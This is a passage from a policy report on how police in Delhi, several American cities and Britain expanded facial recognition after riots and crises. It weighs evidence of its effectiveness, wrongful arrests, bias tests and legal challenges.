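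The joint investigation by The Wire and the Pulitzer Center followed the murder case of Ratan Lal, a head constable shot dead during the riots. The investigating officer said police had identified all 29 accused with AI Vision, a facial recognition product, and Amped FIVE, a tool for enhancing video. Courts have since granted 27 of them bail and discharged one. One of the accused, whom the reporters call Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail before he got bail. His lawyer said police had taken frames of him from street cameras near his home and matched them with a bystander's video of a man throwing a stone. The man in the video wore a white jacket and Ali did not. Another of the accused, called Mohammed, spent about two years in jail. He said the man police took for him was at least five inches taller and resembled him only in wearing a white shirt and black trousers.

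The reporters concluded that police had arrested both men on facial recognition alone. That conclusion rests partly on the defence's account, and no trial has tested it. In court papers covering at least 50 accused people, the reporters also found no record of an identification parade, in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a line of similar-looking people. This finding does not depend on the defence's account. Official guidance for riot investigations tells officers to run camera photographs through facial recognition for leads, and also to hold an identification parade without delay.

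The software can be wrong in these conditions. Rahul Dwivedi, whose company Pelorus Technologies supplied the police, agreed that its accuracy depends on light, camera and angle. Some of the riot images showed faces from the side or people from behind. Good investigators would have expected errors and looked for other evidence. The police also didn't have to tell defendants that facial recognition had matched them to an image, so a defendant might never learn there was a match to challenge. New sub-inspectors get little training in the technology, which takes up one of the 2,620 teaching periods in their national syllabus.

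A senior officer told ThePrint that the inquiry had been meticulous and impartial, and that officers had screened more than 900 video clips. A stronger argument for the police is that, after two days of mob violence with few willing witnesses, detectives need some way to identify thousands of strangers on film, as British police did after the 2011 London riots. A list of lookalikes is a reasonable place to start if detectives treat it like an anonymous tip, but the missing identification parades suggest that the police often did not.

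The riots nonetheless made the practice normal. The police's 2020 annual report called "extensive use of technology" the hallmark of the investigation, and police used facial recognition again after clashes at the Red Fort in 2021 and in Jahangirpuri in 2022. The technology's claimed success was only one reason, since the home ministry had proposed a national facial recognition system before the riots.

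### Live scanning at Jantar Mantar

By February 2025 facial recognition was available on a tenth of 6,630 cameras police had installed around the city. Officers got smart glasses with facial recognition for the Republic Day parade in January 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Delhi Police to Deploy AI Smart Glasses With Facial Recognition*. The Patriot reported that before a gathering at a convention centre in February 2026, police loaded photographs of "repeat protesters" into cameras that sent instant alerts.

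The largest known use came that July, when students protested over leaked examination papers at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site. The police placed four live units at entry and exit points. They told the Supreme Court that between 20 and 26 July the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. In an affidavit reported by Roy in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests only to find those with criminal record*, the police said that the system did not build profiles of everyone present and that the database held only people accused of serious offences, not traffic offenders.

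The police's own figures fit that description poorly. Only 989 of the 2,873 had records of serious crimes such as murder, rape or robbery, according to NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters*. The other 1,884 were listed under other offences. The affidavit didn't show which of the 2,873 had been convicted and which had only been accused.

Then a newspaper checked 205 of the people flagged, all accused of murder, attempted murder or sexual offences, against police, jail and court records. At least 25 of them, or 12 per cent, had been in prison on the day the system placed them at the protest, according to Civilsdaily's summary, *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*. The true error rate among the 205 must be at least that high, because prison records can reveal only the mistakes about people who were in prison that day. Twenty-one of the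 25 matches came on a single day, 25 July, so one faulty camera or setting may explain many of them. In each case, either the software matched the wrong face or the database had the wrong name attached to the right one.

The police answered that a match triggers no action by itself, and that officers must first verify in the field that the person was there. That rule is right, but the police had already told the Supreme Court that they had identified the 2,873 people, while verification was still pending. Checking the prison register would have removed at least 25 of them.

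On 1 September the Supreme Court closed the criminal cases against student protesters across India and barred new ones, but it let the Delhi police open a single case against the 2,873 people on the list (Supreme Court Observer, *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*). The press reported the prisoners three days later. The police have said that their special team will examine only people with serious records. Even so, a protester's legal position now depends partly on whether the software recognised their face.

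### The law in India

India has no law dedicated to facial recognition. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state may intrude on it only if the intrusion has a basis in law, is necessary and proportionate, and comes with procedural safeguards. The missing-children order is a weak legal basis for riot investigations, and an even weaker one for scanning faces at a protest.

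Two newer statutes have not filled the gap. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 lets police collect and store more biometric data from people they arrest. It therefore governs much of what goes into the database, but it sets no rules for when police may search a crowd for those faces. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 broadly exempts criminal investigations and state bodies that the government names. The police rely on their general power to investigate, and say that the law already lets them hold the records they search.

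A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, has asked the Supreme Court to declare indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies unconstitutional and to stop it until Parliament passes a law. According to The Hitavada's *SC agrees to hear plea against Police's use of 'facial recognition'* (2026), Rahim describes a "complete legal vacuum" in his petition, and the court agreed in August to hear it with earlier petitions on the issue. In the Delhi High Court, two students are challenging the 2022 act.

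In October 2026, McConvey reported in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* that the Delhi police were planning AI-equipped riot vans and another network of facial recognition cameras.

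## The United States: the Capitol attack and the New Orleans camera network

While the Delhi police were using facial recognition to match faces from the riots of February 2020, some American cities were banning their police from using it. San Francisco had done so in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Critics objected that the software misidentified Black people more often than white people, and that police should not be able to identify everyone on a street even if the software were accurate.

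Clearview AI, a small New York company, alarmed them most. Police databases usually hold mugshots of people officers have arrested, but Clearview had copied at least 3 billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other sites. Its software returns the pictures that look most like the face an officer submits, with links to the pages they came from, so anyone whose friend once posted a group photo might turn up. After the *New York Times* described the company in January 2020, several large platforms told it to stop copying their pages. In May the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get consent before collecting faceprints, the measurements used to compare faces.

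Clearview already had a persuasive success in a child abuse case. In 2019 a Department of Homeland Security agent was trying to identify a man in photographs of child sexual abuse. A colleague ran the man's face through Clearview, which found him in the background of a stranger's Instagram picture from a bodybuilding show in Las Vegas, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2021. The man is serving 35 years. A mugshot search could hardly have found that picture. In August 2020 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the same department, bought Clearview licences for $224,000, according to The Verge's *ICE just signed a contract with facial recognition company Clearview AI*.

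### How investigators found the Capitol rioters

On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol in Washington while Congress was confirming his election defeat. StateScoop's *Facial recognition use surges after Capitol riot* reported Clearview executives' claim that use of their software jumped 26 per cent the next day. The figure comes from the company and doesn't show how many searches were made, how many concerned the riot or how many identified anyone. A police sergeant in Oxford, Alabama, said the software had produced good leads, which went to the FBI.

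Within a week, Charlie Baker, the governor of Massachusetts, who had recently vetoed a bill that would have banned the technology outright, called it "an important tool for dealing with situations like the one" in Washington. Baker also said that none of the 70 or so people charged by then came from Massachusetts. There was no result yet to cite, so Baker based the argument on the attack itself.

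Prosecutors eventually charged more than 1,500 people, and most of the known evidence suggests that investigators found them through other sources. The FBI published photographs and asked for names, and in March 2021 its director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the public had sent more than 270,000 digital tips. Many rioters had posted their own videos, and relatives, colleagues and former partners recognised them. Investigators also served Google with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to list the phones that were inside an area at a given time. *Wired* reported in 2022 that Google found 5,723 devices in or near the building and gave the FBI account details for 1,535.

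Facial recognition does appear in the court papers. In one case, an FBI agent used a publicly available face search tool on a photograph of a man who had pushed a barricade into police officers. The search led to the Instagram page of the girlfriend of Stephen Randolph, of Kentucky. Undercover agents then visited Randolph at work, where he talked about having been at the Capitol. That conversation supplied much stronger evidence than the face match that had started the case.

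Tips and face matches also overlap. Volunteers who called themselves "sedition hunters" identified hundreds of rioters from video, sometimes with face search websites, and sent the names to the FBI, where they counted as tips. The Justice Department has published no count of prosecutions that began with a face match, so nobody can calculate their share. Face recognition probably mattered most for rioters whom no acquaintance reported. Investigators had easier ways to find the others because the crowd had filmed itself so thoroughly.

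### Clearview finds its customers

Clearview still faced legal limits after the Capitol attack. In May 2022 it settled the ACLU's lawsuit by agreeing to a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private businesses access to its faceprints, and to a five-year ban on selling to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police. Federal agencies could still buy access. A separate class action ended in March 2025, when a judge approved a deal giving the people whose faces Clearview had collected a 23 per cent stake in the company instead of cash, so they now gain if it sells more searches.

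Clearview's federal sales grew. In September 2025 ICE awarded the company a contract worth up to $9.2 million, about 40 times the 2020 purchase, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. Clearview's other customers included the FBI, the Army and the US Marshals Service. Seven months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had taken down its 2023 directive on face recognition, which barred officers from taking enforcement action based solely on a match.

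Clearview's uses changed too. ICE had described it mainly as a tool for child exploitation cases, but the 2025 contract added "assaults against law enforcement officers". 404 Media considered this unusual in *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition*, because the people covered might be those who clash with ICE's own officers during deportation raids. In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection signed a $225,000 contract for access to Clearview's collection, by then more than 60 billion images, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reported that the contract puts the software in Border Patrol intelligence units for "tactical targeting". Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before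 new facial recognition procurement*, reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person cases in September 2026, though according to its records it had already been using Clearview for months.

Agencies made these changes through purchase orders, and a capable tool for finding abused children became one for immigration enforcement without a vote. This is function creep in Koops's sense. The Capitol investigation explains little of it, because ICE was a customer five months before the attack and the large contracts came with the second Trump administration's deportation campaign.

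Immigration agents also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which searches government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images. Agents have used it to scan American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Anderson (2026) reported for NPR, in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, that a planning document describes giving local police the same technology. The federal government may therefore lend facial recognition to police in cities that ban them from buying it.

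### Virginia's one-year ban

Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without its express permission in early 2021, weeks after the Capitol attack across the river. The timing suggests that the riot investigation had not persuaded lawmakers to accept the tool. They reversed themselves a year later, after police lobbied for it, and local departments could use it again from July 2022.

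The new law was narrower than a simple repeal. It listed the permitted uses, forbade police to treat a match as probable cause for an arrest, and required software to recognise at least 98 per cent of faces correctly in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Those tests use particular sets of photographs, and the percentage does not apply to a blurred still from a shop camera. The law also kept live tracking illegal, and in 2025 ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* listed Virginia among four states that barred it. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police* noted that standards for the Virginia state police's use of AI, due in October 2024, were seven months late.

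### New Orleans bans it, then brings it back

New Orleans banned facial recognition because its police were caught using it after the city had denied doing so for years. In November 2020 the local news site The Lens revealed that detectives had been sending pictures to the FBI and the state police, who ran the searches for them. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said, "I had no idea we even had access to this." A month later the council voted 6 to 1 for the ban, which also covered predictive policing, devices that imitate phone masts, and software that tracks people by features such as clothing.

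The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020) explained that the ban still let police use evidence from facial recognition if no city official had produced it, asked for it or known that it was being made. Supporters also lost most of what they had originally wanted, including approval procedures and regular reports for every surveillance system in the city.

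Murders in New Orleans were at their lowest in decades when the council passed the ban. In the first half of 2022 the city had 145 murders, far more per resident than any other American city, and its police force had shrunk. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and a coalition of business and civic groups called for the tools' return. So did Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a councillor and was now district attorney. On 21 July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition in investigations of violent crimes.

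Nobody supporting the change could cite a success. Myers's *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* reports that Councillor Lesli Harris asked a police sergeant how often the department had used the technology before the ban and with what result, and the sergeant didn't know. The Security Industry Association, a trade body for companies that sell security equipment, presented the vote as part of a national shift in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). The timing supports its explanation that violent crime caused the change, which makes New Orleans in 2022 a clear case of a crisis widening a police power without proof that the tool worked.

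Two weeks later the council added safeguards. Its first draft required a judge to approve each request, but the council dropped that rule after the criminal court's judges said they did not understand the technology well enough. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) quotes a member of the public who asked why, in that case, the council had approved the technology. The final version required quarterly reports to the council and banned searches in abortion cases.

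### Thirteen searches and no arrests

Under the new rules, a detective first had to exhaust other ways of identifying a suspect. A supervisor then sent the image to a state intelligence centre, which compared it mainly with mugshots. Several analysts had to agree before the centre returned a name.

The reports soon gave councillors the data they had lacked. Officers made 15 facial recognition requests from October 2022 to July 2023, all concerning Black suspects, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). One request was cancelled and another broke the rules, leaving 13 searches. Five of these returned a name, but no match had led to an arrest. Two were bad matches, detectives arrested a different man in a third case, and the other two cases were still open.

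Thirteen searches are too few to rule out that the technology was occasionally useful. Even if one search in five would eventually lead to an arrest, 13 failures in a row would happen about once in 18 times. But a 2023 federal audit found similar results, with one helpful match from 19 requests. Investigators said they were reluctant to ask again because answers came slowly and seldom contained a match. The strict version of the tool was safe partly because it was seldom used and rarely produced a match.

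By the first section's test for learning, these results should have led the city to narrow the power or at least pause its use. Murders fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, but they also fell in many other American cities, and about one search every three weeks cannot have contributed much to the decline.

### "Just a lead"

During the 2022 debate, the city's public safety director, John Thomas, said police could not get an arrest warrant on facial recognition alone: "It is just a tool for us to say, 'OK, this is a lead'" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Ferguson had earlier compared a match to a tip from someone who sees a photograph on television, and noted that such people also name innocent strangers.

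That same year, in neighbouring Jefferson Parish, the sheriff's office got a warrant for Randal Reid, a Georgia man, over a theft of luxury purses. Software had identified Reid as the suspect, though he said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent about a week in jail. The *New York Times* later reported that the software was Clearview's and that the warrant application mentioned only a "credible source". The judge therefore could not tell from the application that the source was an algorithm.

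By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. In most cases, officers could have cleared the person by checking an alibi, a tattoo or other ordinary evidence. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 for stealing watches, and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023 for a carjacking.

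A second piece of evidence often makes such a match look stronger than it is. In Woodruff's case, the victim picked an old mugshot of Woodruff from six photographs. But the software had selected that picture because it resembled the culprit, so the victim's choice mostly confirmed the resemblance and added little new evidence. Detroit accepted this when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, and its police may no longer hold a photo line-up based on a match alone. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, contains a similar rule and states that a match is not probable cause.

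The eight wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches police run, which Clearview alone put at nearly a million by 2023. But this comparison makes the technology look better than it is, because most searches lead to no arrest, and a wrongly arrested person can complain about facial recognition only after learning that police used it. The warrant in Reid's case did not reveal this. The eight cases do show that a rule that matches are only leads does not ensure that detectives treat them that way. Some opponents would object even if detectives followed the rule. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position that police face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate.

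### Project NOLA

While detectives were making a request or two a month through official channels, some officers were receiving facial matches on their phones.

The matches came from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. Homes, bars, churches and hotels pay it a monthly fee to connect cameras on their property, and its network now has about 5,000 cameras. Lagarde began adding live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 cameras, mostly in and around the French Quarter, have it. They compare every passing face with "hot lists" of around 250 people. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers, who went to find them.

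NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported in December 2025 that some people on the lists were wanted by police or federal agencies, while others were there because Lagarde suspected them of serious crime. Lagarde told the *Washington Post* that the police could not add or remove names. So a private citizen decided whom the cameras looked for, and the police acted on the results without a contract, a supervisor's approval or a report to the council.

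The *Post* revealed the arrangement in May 2025. It found that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, at least four of them for non-violent offences. The 2022 ordinance allowed facial recognition only for violent crimes and missing people, and forbade using it to track people in public. The federal audit did not mention Project NOLA. Its count of 19 requests was accurate, but officers had largely stopped needing to make such requests.

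Defenders saw nothing new in a neighbour with a camera calling the police. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that Williams, the district attorney, said it was no different from "Miss Johnson looking out of her window". But a neighbour at a window cannot recognise 250 suspects or watch 200 corners at once. Police also expected the tips, since officers had installed an app to receive them. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the alerts broke the 2022 ordinance. Ryan Calo, a law professor, called the arrangement a "shell game" that might avoid the constitutional limits on police by leaving the watching to a private group.

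Live matching also makes it harder to treat a match as only a lead. A detective can take days to check a name from a mugshot search, but an officer alerted to someone on a street corner has minutes, and the natural way to check is to stop the person. A stop can also correct a false match, since the person may have identification, and a wrongly stopped passer-by is far better off than Reid was. How often false matches happen depends on the error rate. Suppose the cameras see 50,000 people on a busy day and compare each with 250 faces, making 12.5 million comparisons. If the software is wrong once in a million comparisons, there will be about 12 false alerts a day; if it is wrong once in 100,000, there will be 125. Lagarde says busy days bring hundreds of hits, but one wanted person can cause several by passing many cameras. In Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition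 powers amid privacy backlash*, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that neither Project NOLA nor the police had published logs showing how many hits were right.

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, Ferguson's successor, suspended the alerts in April 2025, first in the district that covers the French Quarter and then citywide. A captain had warned that they might be a problem, and the *Post* had been asking for records since February. Lagarde says Kirkpatrick had earlier assured him that the alerts were within the rules.

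### What the cameras did in two emergencies

After two shocking events, Kirkpatrick asked the council to change the law so that police could get the alerts again, preferably from a system they ran themselves.

At about 3.15 a.m. on 1 January 2025 Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a pickup truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street, killing 14 people. Live facial recognition could not have given warning, because it finds people on a watchlist and no police agency had been looking for Jabbar. Police shot Jabbar dead at the scene, so there was no fugitive to find afterwards. The FBI did use recorded video to retrace Jabbar's movements, including the planting of two bombs in coolers, and to conclude that the attacker had acted alone, but this was ordinary footage that the police could already use. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) mentions the attack as background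 to the debate and does not say that the software helped.

The jail escape is better evidence. On 16 May 2025 ten men broke out of the city's jail. Kirkpatrick said the department used facial recognition that day to identify one of them, and officers caught him in the French Quarter. Two others were caught the same day, and the last of the ten was caught in Atlanta in October. Nobody can know how long the man in the French Quarter would have stayed free without facial recognition, since his photograph was widely shown on the news. Still, the escape is close to the best case for live matching, because police had a short list of dangerous people, good recent photographs and clear authority to arrest them on sight.

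Kirkpatrick's order suspended only the alerts to the city's own officers, and Lagarde kept sending matches to the state police and federal agencies.

The proposed ordinance went well beyond such cases. It allowed live matching for missing people and for 49 actual or attempted crimes, including purse snatching and possessing drugs with intent to distribute. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Nora Ahmed of the ACLU of Louisiana said that the bill used "a once-in-a-decade jail break" to open the technology to other agencies. The evidence would have supported a narrower law that let police scan for escaped prisoners and people wanted for murder. Councillor Eugene Green, who co-wrote the ordinance, also cited two suspects whom the cameras had identified, and asked critics to show where anyone had abused the technology. Critics had almost no way to do this because no logs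 had been published.

### Why the council held back

The council took the ordinance off its agenda in June, postponed it several times and never voted on it. On 21 August Oliver Thomas, the other sponsor and a candidate for mayor, withdrew it. Privacy groups had campaigned hard, but councillors seem to have been swayed most by concerns about who else would get the data.

Since 1 August a new state law, Act 399, had made it a crime for Louisiana officials to refuse requests for help from immigration agencies. The ordinance forbade using the cameras for immigration enforcement, so an officer who obeyed it might commit a felony. Councillor JP Morrell gave this as a reason to vote no, and Thomas's campaign cited the state law and a need for "further study on impacts". A federal court order that restricted the city police's work with ICE offered some protection, but the city was asking judges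 to end it, and one did so that November.

Fear of crime had earlier led New Orleans to loosen its limits on the technology. This time, fear of federal power worked against the technology, and the jail escape did not outweigh it. Green was probably right that many residents would have welcomed the cameras. The ACLU's Sarah Whittington told NPR that the city's idea of building its own system had stalled because officials feared losing control of it to other agencies.

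The private system stayed in place without a vote. Lagarde said in December 2025 that Project NOLA still ran searches for state and federal police and sent the city's police "unsolicited" tips when its cameras spotted someone they were looking for. The city's rules have always let police use matches they did not ask for. Lagarde promises never to help ICE, but the ACLU points out that ICE could subpoena the data. The following April, the ACLU's Stanley (2026) wrote in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the programme was still running despite the claimed pause, and in more troubling ways than the *Post* had first reported.

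Helena Moreno, who had opposed lifting the ban in 2022, became mayor in January 2026. On 31 August her administration declined to apply for the Justice Department's Model Cities programme, which offers $300 million for high-tech policing to local governments that cooperate with deportations, according to Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*. The city was short of money at the time. In June, however, the council had paid for police drones over the French Quarter, and in August it voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on their use, as *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) reported. The council has not approved live facial recognition or required similar reports on it, and Project NOLA's cameras were still operating in the French Quarter that summer.

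## Britain: from the 2011 riots to nationwide live facial recognition

British police now routinely use facial recognition to scan passers-by for people on watchlists, which the New Orleans council has never allowed its officers to do. More than a dozen forces in England and Wales were doing so by 2026, according to *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, a report by Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of the civil liberties group Liberty. Parliament has never passed a law specifically about the practice. Facial recognition had failed almost completely in its first big British investigation, after the riots of August 2011.

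### One match in 4,000

The 2011 riots started in north London after police shot a man dead there, and spread to other English cities. Davis (2021), in *CCTV and the super-recognisers*, reports five deaths and £300 million of damage. Investigators had more than 200,000 hours of footage to search, most of it of poor quality, filmed at night and from above head height. People looking at the images identified about 4,000 rioters, while facial recognition software identified one.

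A few officers of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) did much of this work. Davis, a psychologist, had tested some of them on face recognition that April, and 20 of those went on to identify 600 rioters. The Met later called such people super-recognisers. Most people are good at recognising faces they know, even in bad pictures, but poor at matching strangers. In an experiment at London's Science Museum, 44 per cent of visitors failed to match a good-quality video to the same actor standing beside the screen. Some officers probably did well because they had met the rioters before, an advantage the software did not have.

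Despite this failure, when the investigation closed in 2013 the Met announced a database of suspect images designed to exploit future advances in technology, and a search for more super-recognisers. It then joined a European research project on searching camera footage, which had about €8.5 million in funding. This could be an example of Innes's "failure legitimates expansion", but it was reasonable to expect the software to improve. The American standards agency NIST found that facial recognition became about 20 times better at finding a face in a database between 2014 and 2018. The 2011 result is therefore weak evidence of what today's software can do.

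### A promise during the 2024 riots

On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and rioters attacked a mosque in the town the next evening. On 1 August the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised "wider deployment" of facial recognition, arguing that violent groups were moving from town to town and the police had to be able to follow them.

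The worst violence came after Starmer's promise, when crowds attacked hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth on 4 August. He therefore had no result from the riot investigations to cite, and the crisis alone prompted the promise. The policy itself predated the riots. In October 2023 Chris Philp, policing minister in the previous government, had asked forces to double their use of retrospective facial recognition. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict that a crisis would help advance an existing policy in this way.

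Police eventually charged more than 1,000 people over the riots. Forces ran images through retrospective facial recognition, but they also had officers' body-worn cameras, public appeals and videos that rioters had posted themselves. There is no published figure for how many rioters detectives would have missed without the software.

Live facial recognition would have been little use against rioters the police were not already looking for. It might have helped against known organisers travelling between towns, as Starmer suggested, but the police inspectorate later found no compelling evidence that any particular group had planned or coordinated the disorder.

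### What the Bridges ruling changed

By 2024, British police had been testing live facial recognition for nine years. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Leicestershire Police first used it in public at a music festival in 2015, and the Met ran ten test deployments from 2016 to 2019. Essex University researchers, whom the Met had invited to observe, thought it "highly possible" that a court would find its use unlawful.

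In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's cameras had probably scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. The court found that the rules gave individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges did not consider the scanning of Bridges disproportionate.

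The court objected mainly to missing rules, so police could meet its objection by writing some. Forces did so, and their use of live facial recognition grew. Wilding and Boffey reported in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* that the number of faces scanned had doubled in a year to nearly 5 million. In January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, publicly announced that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50, according to the Morning Star's *Campaigners pledge to fight Mahmood police plan*. Ministers put no law on the expansion before Parliament.

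Police searches of passport and immigration photographs grew with much less publicity. Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* reported that police had been able to search both databases since at least 2020, and that campaigners had discovered a steep rise in the number of searches. People supply a passport photograph to travel, so using it to look for suspects breaches purpose limitation in the ordinary sense, whatever its legal basis, and nobody had announced the change. This use fits Koops's definition of function creep better than the vans do.

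### The Croydon pilot

In 2011, rioters burned down a well-known furniture shop in Croydon, south London. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the town centre, where it had previously used vans. Officers switched the cameras on for 24 operations. About 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people.

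The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* presents this arrest rate as a success, and it may well be a good use of officers' time. Other places have had lower yields. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for every 18,800 faces, according to *Guardian* figures quoted in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Statewatch also reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. That cannot cover all of London, since Croydon's arrest total alone rose from about 100 in January to 173 by the end of March.

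The cameras contributed more to some arrests than to others. The Met's examples include a man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November, whom detectives were presumably already trying hard to find, and a 36-year-old woman who had been at large for more than 20 years after missing court over an assault in 2004. Police would probably never have caught her without the cameras, but she was only 14 or 15 at the time of the case.

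The Met's use of the technology elsewhere provides a better example. Cameras flagged David Cheneler, a sex offender, and officers found him with a six-year-old girl, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026). An ordinary patrol would have had no reason to stop him. The case is good evidence that live facial recognition can protect someone, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

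The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 per cent. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, repeated both figures when it proposed new laws that November. Neither figure shows how much the cameras contributed to the fall, because there was no comparison area.

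Suppose the town centre had 1,000 crimes in the earlier period and 895 in the later one, a fall of 10.5 per cent. If crime in similar town centres without the cameras fell 8 per cent, Croydon would have had 920 crimes anyway, and the cameras could explain 25 of the 105 fewer crimes. If it fell 12 per cent in those centres, Croydon did slightly worse than they did. The LASER zones in Los Angeles looked much less successful once the inspector general compared them with the rest of the city.

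The comparison has two other problems. The Met chose Croydon partly for its high crime, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and crime tends to fall anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. The Met also chose Croydon because it had used facial recognition there before, so it was probably using the technology there in the earlier year too.

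The short time the cameras were on is another reason to doubt that they reduced crime. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 100 hours, or just over 2 per cent of the hours in six months. The cameras could still have reduced crime the rest of the time if the people arrested were prolific local offenders, or if other offenders stayed away. The first explanation is plausible, since 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests had happened in Croydon. The Met could test the cameras' effect fairly cheaply by choosing a set of similar town centres, installing the next cameras in a random half of them, and comparing the two halves.

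### False alerts and bias

The Croydon cameras produced one false alert, and officers quickly established who the person was, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. That is remarkably few, as the software would have made about 7 billion comparisons if the watchlist had held 15,000 people. The objection that the technology doesn't work was strong in Delhi but is weak here. However, a system strict enough to avoid wrong matches will also miss more of the people on the watchlist, and the Met has no easy way to count them.

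One false alert can't show whether errors fall more on one group than another, so the police rely on laboratory tests for that. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found no bias by ethnicity, age or sex in the algorithm used in the government's new vans "at the settings used by police", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*. Lowering the score needed for a match produces more false alerts and can make them fall unevenly across groups.

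This had already happened with retrospective searches. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of the software that forces use to search the national police database. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match for 5.5 per cent of Black people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 0.04 per cent of white people. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates then reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.

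That reversal is what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback, and the public learned of it only from leaked or released documents. Forces seem to have treated the drop in possible matches as an equal loss of correct ones. Some of the lost matches were no doubt useful, but the drop does not show how many were correct. The Home Office says it has tested an unbiased replacement, which forces can start using in 2027.

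### What the High Court decided

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. The software had mistaken him for his brother, who, according to a post on the media law blog Inforrm, was on the watchlist while on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

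Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition. They argued that the policy left officers so free to choose where to use the technology, and against whom, that it did not count as "law" under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention allows the state to interfere with privacy, expression and assembly only under rules whose application people can foresee. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle.

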